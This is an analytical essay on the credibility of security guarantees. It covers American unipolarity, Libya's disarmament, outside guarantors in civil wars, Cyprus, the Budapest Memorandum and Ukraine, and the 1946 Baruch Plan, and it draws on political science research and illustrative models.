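Monteiro supported his argument with a count of wars between states. He counted each great power separately for every year, so a year with eight great powers adds eight to the total. The last row below regroups his figures by calendar year:

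| | 1816–1945 | 1946–1989 | 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers | Up to eight | Two | One |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average number of great powers at war in a year | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The United States spent a much larger share of its time at war than earlier great powers had. Eleven of its thirteen years at war were due to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. But in an average year fewer great powers were at war than before 1946, because there were fewer great powers. By that measure, the period was less peaceful than the Cold War but more peaceful than the century before 1946.

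Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He wrote that on almost any other measure, such as the number of wars or a person's chance of dying in one, the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the seventeenth century. He also noted that fighting insurgents in those two countries accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990, which a theory of wars between states has trouble explaining.

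Wohlforth conceded that his 1999 argument applied only to major powers, and even then only if the United States chose to stay involved. A low level of violence also does not show that American power caused it. Mueller, in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, attributes the peace to a general aversion to international war that does not depend on the United States.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (2015), by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, discusses the 2014 book in which Monteiro expanded his theory. By then the United States had been at war for 14 of its 24 years as the dominant power. Michael Beckley, a political scientist, objected that any strong state faces the commitment problem with any weak enemy, however many great powers there are. During the Cold War, both superpowers repeatedly clashed with minor powers. He argued that without a rival, the United States has less reason to care what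 happens in distant countries, so its promise to leave them alone may be more credible.

Monteiro replied that the lack of a protector makes an existing problem worse. But he no longer wanted to compare the peacefulness of different systems, because wars are so rare that a fair test would need decades or centuries of data. He claimed only that his mechanism explained one of the major conflicts, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a much weaker claim than the 59% figure suggests, but it is easier to defend.

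The years since then have been bloodier. Wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have each killed hundreds of thousands of people, by common estimates. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States armed Ukraine but did not fight Russia, which fits Monteiro's view that nuclear weapons protect their owners from the dominant power. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a great power to defend it. These events count against the hope that American strength would keep the world peaceful, unless American dominance had already ended.

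### How scholars describe the balance with China

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks (2023) ranks the United States and China as the two most powerful countries and finds that no other country comes close to either. In an earlier article, Brooks and Wohlforth had called unipolarity inadequate for measuring how the American position has changed since 1991. They expected the United States to remain the only state capable of being a superpower for a long time, but put China in its own category.

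*The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) takes a less favourable view of the American lead, arguing that China needs only enough technology that works well, not the best, to influence major events, and that the American advantage might not decide a war between the two. Quillette's *The Multipolarity Mirage* (2025) reviews a book by the foreign policy scholar Emma Ashford, who wants the United States to defend fewer interests and adapt to a world it no longer dominates.

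Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Monteiro counted a state as a great power only if it could sustain military operations outside its own region, so the world would stay unipolar even if China dominated East Asia. That definition helps explain why the United States could invade Iraq without worrying about China, but it is less useful for judging the risk of a war over Taiwan, which would take place in China's own region.

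Unlike the Tokugawa shogunate, the United States did not stop its main potential rival from growing richer. Monteiro thought the American lead could last if the United States accommodated China's growth, since nuclear weapons already ensured China's survival. He argued that trying to slow that growth would give China a reason to build forces to match America's. He counted limits on trade and investment as such attempts, and US restrictions on advanced chip exports since 2022 arguably qualify.

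Beckley doubted that restraint would be enough. China had increased its defence budget by 170% in a decade and openly wanted changes to the existing order, including an end to Taiwan's quasi-independence. If he is right, American dominance postponed a dangerous power shift without preventing it.

### Libya gives up its weapons programmes

In December 2003, after long negotiations, Libya announced that it would give up its weapons of mass destruction programmes and admit inspectors without conditions. Monteiro attributes the decision partly to an implicit threat of military action, since the United States had invaded Iraq that spring. Washington and London praised Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. He later visited Paris, and France made a $10 billion deal with Libya, according to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), an analysis from a website about North Korea. In 2005 a South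 Korean newspaper reported that the country's foreign minister had gone to Libya to ask Gaddafi to persuade Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader, to disarm too.

In early 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he used his army against them. The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March. Two days later French jets were the first to bomb his troops, and American forces began their strikes the same day. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew him, and he died in their custody that October.

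The American government's stated reason for attacking Libya was unrelated to weapons programmes. *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* (2011), from AFRICOM, the American military command for Africa, describes strikes limited in nature, duration and scope, meant to enforce a UN Security Council resolution and prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. On this account, the United States would not have attacked Libya without the uprising, and had not disarmed it in order to invade it.

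That may well be true, but it does not remove the commitment problem. By 2011 both the United States and France had new presidents, and a new crisis gave them a reason for war that nobody was considering in 2003. Gaddafi needed an assurance that would survive such changes, and no one could give him one. Any assurance strong enough to protect him in 2011 would also have protected him while he attacked his own people.

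It is harder to say what Muammar Gaddafi lost by disarming. Libya had no nuclear weapons in 2003, and if he had kept trying to build them, the United States might have attacked him sooner. A finished arsenal would probably have made the 2011 intervention much more dangerous. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a *New York Times* analysis from the first weeks of the 2011 unrest, which found that Libya was much easier to deal with without nuclear weapons.

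### What North Korea said about Libya

On 22 March, within days of the first strikes, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with "such sweet words as 'guarantee of security'", as quoted in *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, an article in the American communist newspaper Workers World. The Deccan Herald reported that he also called his country's policy of putting the military first a "very valuable deterrent for averting a war".

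38 North expected Libya's example to end any debate in Pyongyang about giving up the nuclear programme. It was at least the third such example in two decades. The Soviet Union fell apart after Mikhail Gorbachev ended the arms race, and the United States invaded Iraq even though Saddam Hussein had accepted intrusive foreign monitoring. After a later nuclear test, North Korea's state news agency cited the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned nuclear programmes halfway, as quoted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

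Libya cannot have caused North Korea's decision to build the bomb. Monteiro dates the programme to the 1960s, and Nautilus Institute's *North Korean Nuclear Statements (2002-2010)* includes official comments on a nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea had also made the same argument before, about Iraq. In a statement summarised in OODA Loop's *N. Korea*, it said the war there proved that accepting inspections and dismantling its programme would lead to an American invasion.

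These statements are weak evidence of what North Korean leaders privately believed. A government that wanted nuclear weapons for prestige, or to trade for aid, would have said the same. Still, the attack on Libya gave every such government a good argument for keeping its weapons, and it made American assurances harder to believe, whether or not North Korea would ever have accepted one.

### Why more power can make promises less credible

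According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, strong states get their way through threats only about a third of the time. He argues that their targets often expect punishment even if they comply, and so have little reason to give in. Steps that make a threat more credible can make the promise not to carry it out if the target complies less credible. He examines efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

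Suppose that a government values its weapons programme at 0.4 and would lose 1 if the dominant power attacked. It expects a 60% chance of attack if it keeps the programme and a 10% chance if it gives the programme up. Disarming saves it an expected 0.5, so it disarms. Now suppose that the dominant power grows stronger, and the two chances rise to 90% and 60%. The threat is worse than before, but disarming saves only 0.3, so the government keeps its programme. (These numbers are illustrative.)

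A weak state may also fear that one concession will bring further demands, as Finland did in 1939. In the 2015 debate, Monteiro cited work by the political scientist Todd Sechser that explains how this fear leads small states to defy much stronger ones, because they want a reputation for being hard to coerce.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that the credibility of such promises depends on a state's power and its reputation for restraint. A dominant state that has spared governments that complied should therefore find the next one easier to persuade. But such a reputation takes years to build, and a new leader can ruin it with a single war. Other governments may also learn more from what happened to Gaddafi than from American restraint in easy cases.

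### Protecting allies from each other's fears

America's promises to protect allies probably did more to ease security dilemmas than its promises to spare enemies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have nuclear-armed neighbours and the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but none has done so. If Japan built a bomb, South Korea might want one too, and American protection gives both less reason to build one. Monteiro explains American guarantees in Asia this way, though Taiwan's is informal. He quotes the political scientist Robert Lieber, who expected all three to have a strong motive to acquire nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew.

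This prediction is untested because the United States has not withdrawn. The Cold War record is mixed. Beckley points out that only some minor powers received guarantees from a great power, and that most of those still developed or considered nuclear weapons because they feared their protector would abandon them. France tested its first bomb in 1960, eleven years after it joined NATO. South Korea and Taiwan both ran secret weapons programmes in the 1970s, which American pressure helped to stop.

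Those two cases suggest that American protection gave Washington leverage over its allies as well as reassuring them. An ally that built a bomb risked losing the guarantee, whereas North Korea had no American guarantee to lose. Alliances may therefore have restrained their members partly through the threat of losing protection, which is closer to enforcement than to reassurance.

Beckley also noted in 2015 that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. Syria may be an exception, since Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. A calming effect from American power could explain the small number of new programmes, but so could treaties, inspections and the high cost of a bomb.

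Protecting one state can alarm another. Monteiro expects states to be most likely to resist the dominant power when it protects their local rivals. The alliance with the United States made South Korea safer, but it also placed American forces next to North Korea. An overseer that protected both sides equally might avoid this, if both believed it would.

### Force without an accepted judge

Superior force allowed the United States to deter rivals for leadership and drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Neither task required other countries to see it as impartial, and an ally may even prefer a protector openly biased in its favour. Enforcing agreements between rivals is different, because someone has to decide who broke the agreement, and the losing side needs a reason to accept the decision.

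Sometimes both sides did accept an American decision. In July 1999 President Clinton demanded that Pakistan pull its forces out of Kargil, and it withdrew them within weeks, though the Indian army was also attacking them. The United States obtained the Security Council's approval for its own wars when it could. The Council authorised force against Iraq in 1990 and against Libya in 2011, but not the wars over Kosovo in 1999 or in Iraq in 2003.

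In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on its own judgement that the country had weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors found none afterwards. China, France and Russia had opposed authorising the war, but no major power did much to stop it. More military power would have made the invasion easier without making the judgement more accurate.

The Council's resolution on Libya allowed states to protect civilians, but Russia and China, which had abstained, later accused NATO of using it to overthrow the government. The United States, like the Council's four other permanent members, can veto any resolution against itself. So a disarmed state that believed the United States had broken its word could complain to the Council, but the Council could not order the United States to stop.

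## Outside guarantors in civil wars, Cyprus and Ukraine

When Libya gave up its weapons programmes, its ruler had to rely on promises from countries that had been his enemies. Rivals do not have to rely only on each other if they have a guarantor, an outside party that promises to protect them if the other side breaks their agreement. Foreign governments have often offered such guarantees after civil wars, because peace in a civil war usually requires at least one side to give up its army.

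### Why civil wars rarely end in a settlement

Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars from that period to find out why in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the 41 wars, and in all but one of those they drafted at least a ceasefire. This counts against the explanation many scholars gave, that the enemies hated each other too much to compromise or wanted something they could not share, such as control of the government. The two sides often settled the political and economic questions first and then broke off talks over who would protect them once they disarmed.

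After a war between states, each army goes home. If one state then breaks the agreement, the other is about as safe as it was before signing. Enemies in a civil war must afterward live in one country with one army, so each has to dissolve the force that protects it. They can disarm gradually and in matched steps, but Walter points out that each side will eventually become too weak to defend itself alone, and an opponent who means to cheat only has to wait until then. A side may reject even a disarmament plan that is 95% safe if the remaining 5% means annihilation.

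In 1977 Robert Mugabe, a leader of the African rebels fighting white minority rule in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said he would rather control the army and let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than the other way round. Rivals who handed their weapons to an AI enforcer would be in much the same position as civil war factions that disarm.

### Six guarantees and six settlements

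Walter counted a guarantee if an outside power promised, openly or by its actions, to protect the sides while they carried out the agreement. She graded it weak if a foreign leader only made a public promise, moderate if at least 500 soldiers arrived beforehand, and strong if at least 10,000 did. She counted a settlement as a success if the sides had really bargained over it and if it left the opposition intact and ended the war for at least five years.

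All six wars with a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Many of those 35 wars never reached serious talks, so it is fairer to compare the six with the 11 that did, of which two ended in a successful settlement. Those two were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the rivals had no organised armies of their own to dissolve.

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Grade | Terms between the sides |
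|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | Personal promise from the emperor of Ethiopia | Weak | A southern regional government with its own revenue; troops in the south half northern, half southern |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | Moderate | Majority rule; whites kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house and control of the air force |
| Nicaragua, 1989 | 800 Venezuelan paratroopers and 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers | Moderate | Zones that the rebels could police themselves; the defeated president's brother stayed on as head of the army |
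| Dominican Republic, 1965 | US-led inter-American force | Moderate | Extensive sharing of political and military power |
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | Strong | A cabinet of two government and two opposition leaders |
| Lebanon, 1976 | 30,000 Syrian troops | Strong | Military terms only |

The sides needed less outside force when the agreement left each some power of its own. Walter argues in *Committing to Peace* (2002) that they need both an outside guarantee while they disarm and a guaranteed share of the first government afterwards.

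Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others, and skilled mediators made little difference unless their governments also offered protection. A military stalemate helped somewhat, perhaps because each side learned that the other could not easily overrun it.

Six cases is a small sample, and the perfect record depends partly on how Walter coded the wars. Most historians date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, which makes it odd to count the 1976 agreement as a success. In Chad in 1979, three African countries were supposed to supply a neutral force, but it did not arrive on time, and the new government collapsed within months. Walter counts this as a war without a guarantee, which makes sense for measuring whether protection works once it is in place. But the warring sides have to decide whether to disarm before they know if protection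 will come, so from their point of view the guarantee in Chad failed.

Outside powers may also offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. Walter's best evidence against this is Uganda, where the government and the rebels agreed in December 1985 on a new army and a division of posts. They then asked four countries for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, and nobody carried out the agreement. The agreement seems to have failed for lack of a guarantee, though Britain and Canada may have declined because they expected it to fail.

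### Do peacekeepers go to the easy cases?

Peacekeeping after 1989 provides many more cases. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) covers 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since 1944. War resumed in 42% of those without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them, which suggests peacekeepers make almost no difference.

Peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile. They went to only 11% of the wars that ended in victory, which usually leaves the loser unable to fight again, but to more than 60% of those that ended in a treaty and more than 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Fortna compares this to medicine, where the sickest patients get the most treatment. Among wars since the Cold War that had no clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them.

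She then estimated how peacekeepers changed the risk that a peace which had lasted so far would fail. Her estimates allow for how the war ended, how long and deadly it was, how many factions fought, and the country's wealth, exports, army and history of democracy. For the years since 1989 they imply these reductions in risk:

| Type of mission | While peacekeepers were present | Also counting the time after they left |
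|---|---|---|
| Observers, usually unarmed | 81% | 94% |
| Traditional: lightly armed troops | 86% | 83% |
| Multidimensional: troops plus police, election monitors or administrators | 53% | 84% |
| Enforcement: stronger forces that may act without consent | 43% | 73% |
| All missions | 68% | 84% |

The overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between types of mission are much less certain, because the estimates rest on only 51 periods of peace. Over the whole period since 1947, the estimated reduction while peacekeepers were present was 32%, which could be due to chance. Fortna thinks her data probably omit many short ceasefires that collapsed without peacekeepers. If so, the true effect is larger.

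A more serious problem is that most missions need the sides' consent. Sides that invite peacekeepers may already be more willing to keep the peace than sides that refuse them, and no statistic on deaths or exports measures that willingness. That difference could also help explain why consent-based missions appear to do better than enforcement missions.

Later studies mostly agree that peacekeeping works. Craig (2007) reports Fortna's later estimate, in the Columbia Magazine article *Pay for Peace*, that UN peacekeepers since the Cold War had cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80%. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical research, including some of their own, in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace, despite peacekeeping's well-known problems.

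In their 2014 article *Beyond Keeping Peace*, the political scientists Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied ongoing wars instead. They found fewer battle deaths where the UN had sent more armed troops, but no such effect for police or observers. Observers may therefore help preserve a ceasefire that both sides want but do little to stop armies that are still fighting.

### How a small force can protect a large one

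The 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers in Zimbabwe could not have defeated either army. Britain stationed them at the camps where rebel fighters assembled after the ceasefire, so that anyone attacking the rebels would also have to attack British and other Commonwealth troops. Mugabe later called this "the really vital element", because it kept Rhodesian forces from attacking the camps.

A force used in this way is a trip wire, valuable because of what its government would do if it were attacked. Suppose, for illustration, that a side would gain 0.3 by attacking if the guarantor stayed out and lose 0.5 if the guarantor fought back. It will hold off if it thinks the chance of a response is above 37.5%. A few hundred soldiers can be enough to deter an attack if their deaths would make it hard for their government to do nothing.

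They can also have the opposite effect. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when extremists began the genocide of the Tutsi in April 1994. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day. Belgium then withdrew its contingent, the best equipped in the force, and the Security Council voted to cut the mission to 270. The killers had guessed correctly that Belgium cared more about its soldiers than about the peace agreement those soldiers were there to support.

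Walter expected unarmed observers to be of little use, but Fortna's results count against this. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also questions whether the forceful guarantees Walter describes are necessary. El Salvador's government and rebels made peace in 1992 under a UN mission that had observers and police but no combat troops, and the war has not resumed.

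Observers deal with the security dilemma more than with the commitment problem. They can tell each side whether the other's troops are where they should be, which makes a surprise attack harder and keeps a stray shooting from turning into a battle. In *Q&A*, an interview by Legatis (2011), Fortna says peacekeepers ease each side's fears about the other's intentions and also make peace more rewarding than war. They have sometimes used cash to make peace more rewarding. Fortna told Craig that the UN paid rebel leaders in Mozambique not to return to war, which she called "blatant co-option, and it worked".

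### When the guarantor leaves

A guarantor that protects the sides only until they have disarmed may leave them defenceless. Walter found that in Laos and Vietnam in the 1970s, fighting resumed soon after outside forces withdrew. She concluded that a guarantor should stay at least until a new government and a new national army are in place.

Fortna's results are more encouraging. She found that peacekeeping reduced the risk of war by more when she included the years after missions left, so peace often outlasted them. But her tests suggest that the protection weakens over time. The UN left Cambodia in September 1993, and the parties in the new government fought each other in July 1997.

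Emperor Haile Selassie's promise to the southern Sudanese lasted two years, because Ethiopian army officers overthrew him in 1974. The agreement survived until 1983, when Sudan's president dissolved the southern regional government and the war began again. In Zimbabwe, the guarantee covered the transition from white rule but not relations between the two rebel movements. The Commonwealth force left soon after the 1980 election, and within a few years Mugabe's army had killed thousands of civilians in the region that supported his rival, Joshua Nkomo.

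Guarantors can also stay too long. *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace* points out that the six oldest UN missions have lasted a combined total of more than 300 years, with no negotiations to resolve any of the conflicts. *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* dismisses the idea that peacekeepers help rivals reach a settlement as mostly wishful thinking. If a ceasefire is safe and leaders lose little by keeping it, they may see no need for painful concessions. Dorn and Collins (2020), in *Peacekeeping Works*, defend the UN against the related charge that it organises elections, declares victory and leaves the causes of war in place.

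### Cyprus: guarantors with clients of their own

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. Close to four fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots, many of whom wanted union with Greece, and nearly a fifth were Turkish Cypriots, many of whom wanted partition. The constitution was a compromise that provided for a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each with a veto over foreign policy and defence.

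In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed Cyprus's independence, its territory and the basic articles of its constitution. The treaty prohibited partition and union with another state. If anyone broke it, the guarantors had to consult each other. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone, with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" the treaty created.

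The guarantors were strong and had forces on the island. Greece and Turkey each kept a few hundred soldiers there under a separate *Treaty of Alliance* (1960), which also created a committee of their foreign ministers and Cyprus's. Britain kept two military bases. But the Treaty of Guarantee allowed each of the three to act without requiring it to, and it named no judge to decide whether someone had broken the treaty or whether a response had gone too far.

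The constitution broke down after three years. In late 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed amendments that would have removed the vetoes. Fighting broke out, Turkish Cypriots left or lost their places in the government, and many moved into armed enclaves. UN peacekeepers arrived in 1964, but the guarantors never restored the constitution. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1976), one peer said that Turkish Cypriots had felt like second-class citizens for more than a decade after the treaty.

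On 15 July 1974 the military government of Greece, itself a guarantor, backed a coup against Makarios. The new president, Nikos Sampson, was a well-known supporter of union. Turkey's prime minister flew to London to propose joint action, and Britain refused. Turkey landed troops on 20 July, citing its right under the treaty.

Within days the Greek military government fell and Sampson resigned. The speaker of the Cypriot parliament took over as acting president, as the constitution provided. If Turkey's aim had been to reverse the coup, it had largely succeeded. But in mid-August, after peace talks in Geneva broke down, its forces advanced again and occupied more than a third of the island. Well over 100,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and most of the Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. The invasion divided the country, even though the treaty Turkey had used to justify it prohibited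 partition.

Defenders of the second advance can reply that reversing the coup would only have restored the situation of early July 1974, when Turkish Cypriots had already lost the rights the treaty guaranteed. The original arrangement had broken down a decade earlier. Any promise to restore an old order can face this difficulty, but the difficulty hardly justifies creating a very different order by force.

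Turkish Cypriots generally regard Turkey's landing as a rescue, and Greek Cypriots as an invasion. Greece had discredited itself with both communities by backing the coup. Britain disappointed many people by doing nothing. A House of Commons committee concluded that Britain had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military means to intervene. In its reply (Hansard, 1976), the government accused the committee of ignoring evidence and failing to be impartial. Michael argues in *The British role in creating Greek-Turkish Divisions in Colonial Cyprus* that Britain and the United States supported the invasion. Other historians dispute this.

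The UN peacekeepers could not stop the army of Turkey, one of the guarantors. There has been no major fighting since August 1974, with Turkish troops in the north and the UN patrolling a buffer zone, but the island is still divided. The guarantee was one of the main obstacles when reunification talks failed in 2017. Greek Cypriots wanted to abolish Turkey's right to intervene, and Turkish Cypriots did not feel safe without it.

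### Ukraine: promises without enforcement

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In December 1994 Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, and Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. It had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996.

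In return, the other three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to ask the Security Council to help Ukraine if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to defend it. The American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because they used "guarantees" for promises of military help, such as those to NATO allies.

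In 2014 Russia seized and annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for consultations, but Russia's foreign minister would not take part. President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and Western governments imposed sanctions. In February 2022, days after President Zelensky again called for consultations, Russia launched a full-scale invasion and vetoed another resolution.

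Britain and the United States arguably did everything the Budapest Memorandum required of them. The memorandum was weak because it relied on Russia to keep its own promise, and the only institution it named was the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Britain and the United States also lacked the soldiers and treaty rights in Ukraine that the guarantors had in Cyprus.

Ukraine probably could not simply have kept the nuclear weapons as a deterrent. It would have needed to gain control of them, replace them as they aged, and withstand pressure from both Moscow and Washington. But the weapons might have protected it, and nobody replaced that protection when it gave them up. In this respect, Ukraine in 1994 was more like a faction disarming after a civil war than a state that keeps its army after a war with another state.

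Russia and Ukraine discussed a stronger guarantee in the spring of 2022. Under a draft treaty, Ukraine would have become neutral, and a group of states that included Russia would have come to its defence if anyone attacked. Russian negotiators proposed that the guarantors act only if all of them agreed, which would have let Russia veto any response to its own attack.

The question was still open in late 2026. According to UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026), Washington was pressing Kyiv to reach a deal by January 2027. *Расторгнуть контакт* (Rublev and Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that the United States was offering guarantees outside NATO, while Russia opposed foreign troops and any NATO presence in Ukraine.

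Zelensky discussed the guarantees with NATO's top commander on 30 November (Reuters, *Ukraine's Zelensky Discusses Security Guarantees With Top Nato Commander*, 2026). Officials from Ukraine, the United States, five European countries, the EU and NATO reviewed progress on 4 December. In a joint statement, they called the guarantees essential to a settlement and urged Russia to agree on a date for talks (British Prime Minister's Office, *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation*, 2026).

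Russia objects to foreign troops in Ukraine, the part of a guarantee that would do most to make it believable. Since 2025 Britain and France have led planning for a multinational force that would go to Ukraine after a ceasefire. An attack on this force could draw the countries that sent it into the war, which is presumably one reason Russia rejects it. Russia might also fear that Ukraine would take more risks with foreign troops on its soil, or that the troops would stay for other purposes. Russia would find promises of weapons and money easier to accept, but they would leave Ukraine to do the fighting.

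Ukraine would keep its own army under either arrangement, so it would not depend entirely on the guarantee. This makes its problem easier than that of the factions Walter studied. For the guarantee to work, Russia would still have to believe that another attack would fail or bring losses that outweighed the gains.

### Having a stake and being impartial

A guarantee is believable only if the guarantor cares enough about the agreement to bear the burden of enforcing it. Walter's examples of sufficient motives are old colonial ties, strategic interests, investments and alliances. Most of these would also give the guarantor a reason to favour one side. Howard (2022), in *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think*, contrasts peacekeepers with counterinsurgency forces, which arrive without the consent of both sides and fight for the government. But the UN's member states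 often have little at stake in the countries where they keep the peace, so they may leave when the mission becomes dangerous.

This illustrative model of the trade-off goes beyond Walter's own argument. Let *S* be what the agreement is worth to the guarantor, *c* what it loses by punishing a breach, and *b* what it gains if the side it favours comes out ahead. The guarantor will punish the other side if *S* + *b* > *c*, but it will punish the side it favours only if *S* − *b* > *c*.

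Suppose *c* is 0.3. A guarantor with no favourite that values the agreement at only 0.1 will punish nobody, as Belgium showed in Rwanda. If the agreement is worth 0.4 to it and its favourite's success is worth 0.3, it will punish the other side but not its favourite, since 0.4 − 0.3 is less than 0.3. The other side can foresee this and has little reason to disarm. If the agreement is worth 0.7 instead, the guarantor will punish either side, since 0.7 − 0.3 is more than 0.3.

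This would explain why Walter found that guarantors did not have to be strictly neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, which made it easier for them to accept majority rule. But Britain badly wanted to end a colonial problem that had embarrassed it for 14 years, so it had a strong interest in making the agreement work. Each side also had a way out if Britain failed it. Many rebel camps were near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, and white settlers could keep British citizenship.

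Turkey cared a great deal about Cyprus, but much more about Turkish Cypriots than about the shared constitution. It was also far stronger than the Greek Cypriots, who could do little to stop it once it decided to act. A guarantor biased towards the weaker side can reassure people who would otherwise be at the mercy of the majority. But when that guarantor is stronger than anyone on the island, the majority needs protection from it too.

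How much a guarantor wants for itself matters for the same reason. The Commonwealth troops left Zimbabwe within months. Syrian troops entered Lebanon in 1976 and stayed until 2005, and Syria dominated the country's politics for much of that time. In the oilfield model, the rivals will accept a guarantor only if they expect it to take less than a war would destroy. A written time limit may reassure them, but it also lets a side that plans to cheat know how long to wait.

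How much a guarantor risks by punishing a breach depends on who commits it. After Russia's 2022 invasion, the United States and Britain were willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on Ukraine's independence, but not to risk a nuclear war with Russia over it.

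## The Baruch Plan of 1946: rivals who could not agree to create an enforcer

Great powers have no outside guarantor strong enough to protect them from each other, so they would have to create one and agree to obey it. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed doing this in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The talks lasted six months, and both countries' bomb programmes continued throughout.

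### What the United States proposed

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch thought it would not recognise cheating unless it knew more than any government.

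The Authority's monopoly would also make inspection easier. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors would not have to guess why a country was running one. But the Authority's plants would be spread around the world, and a government might seize those on its territory. Baruch estimated that the government could then build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

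Baruch therefore wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto in these cases. He said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. He explained that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon.

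Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that March. Their proposal relied on warning more than punishment. According to the section on the transition in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a country that seized international plants would reveal its warlike intentions, giving other countries time to take over the plants on their own soil and arm themselves. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this approach as relying on transparency and cooperation, not immediate punishment.

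The consultants did not trust inspection alone, so their Authority would have owned and run all uranium mining and every dangerous plant. But they left it to other governments to respond to a breach. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, so he added the penalties and the ban on vetoes. He also left more mining and refining to private companies (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

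### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a much simpler treaty. The Australian delegation to the United Nations reported home that countries that joined would promise not to use or make atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

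Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. The historian David Holloway traces what followed through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, so Moscow could presumably have vetoed any punishment they recommended.

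In his final proposals, which Gromyko cabled to Moscow (Wilson Center, 1946), Baruch accepted that a ban on atomic weapons was essential but said that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it from countries that cheated.

On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's terms, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto and said the plan violated the UN Charter. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the plan to abolish the veto needed Soviet consent.

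*International Control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy's OSTI, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

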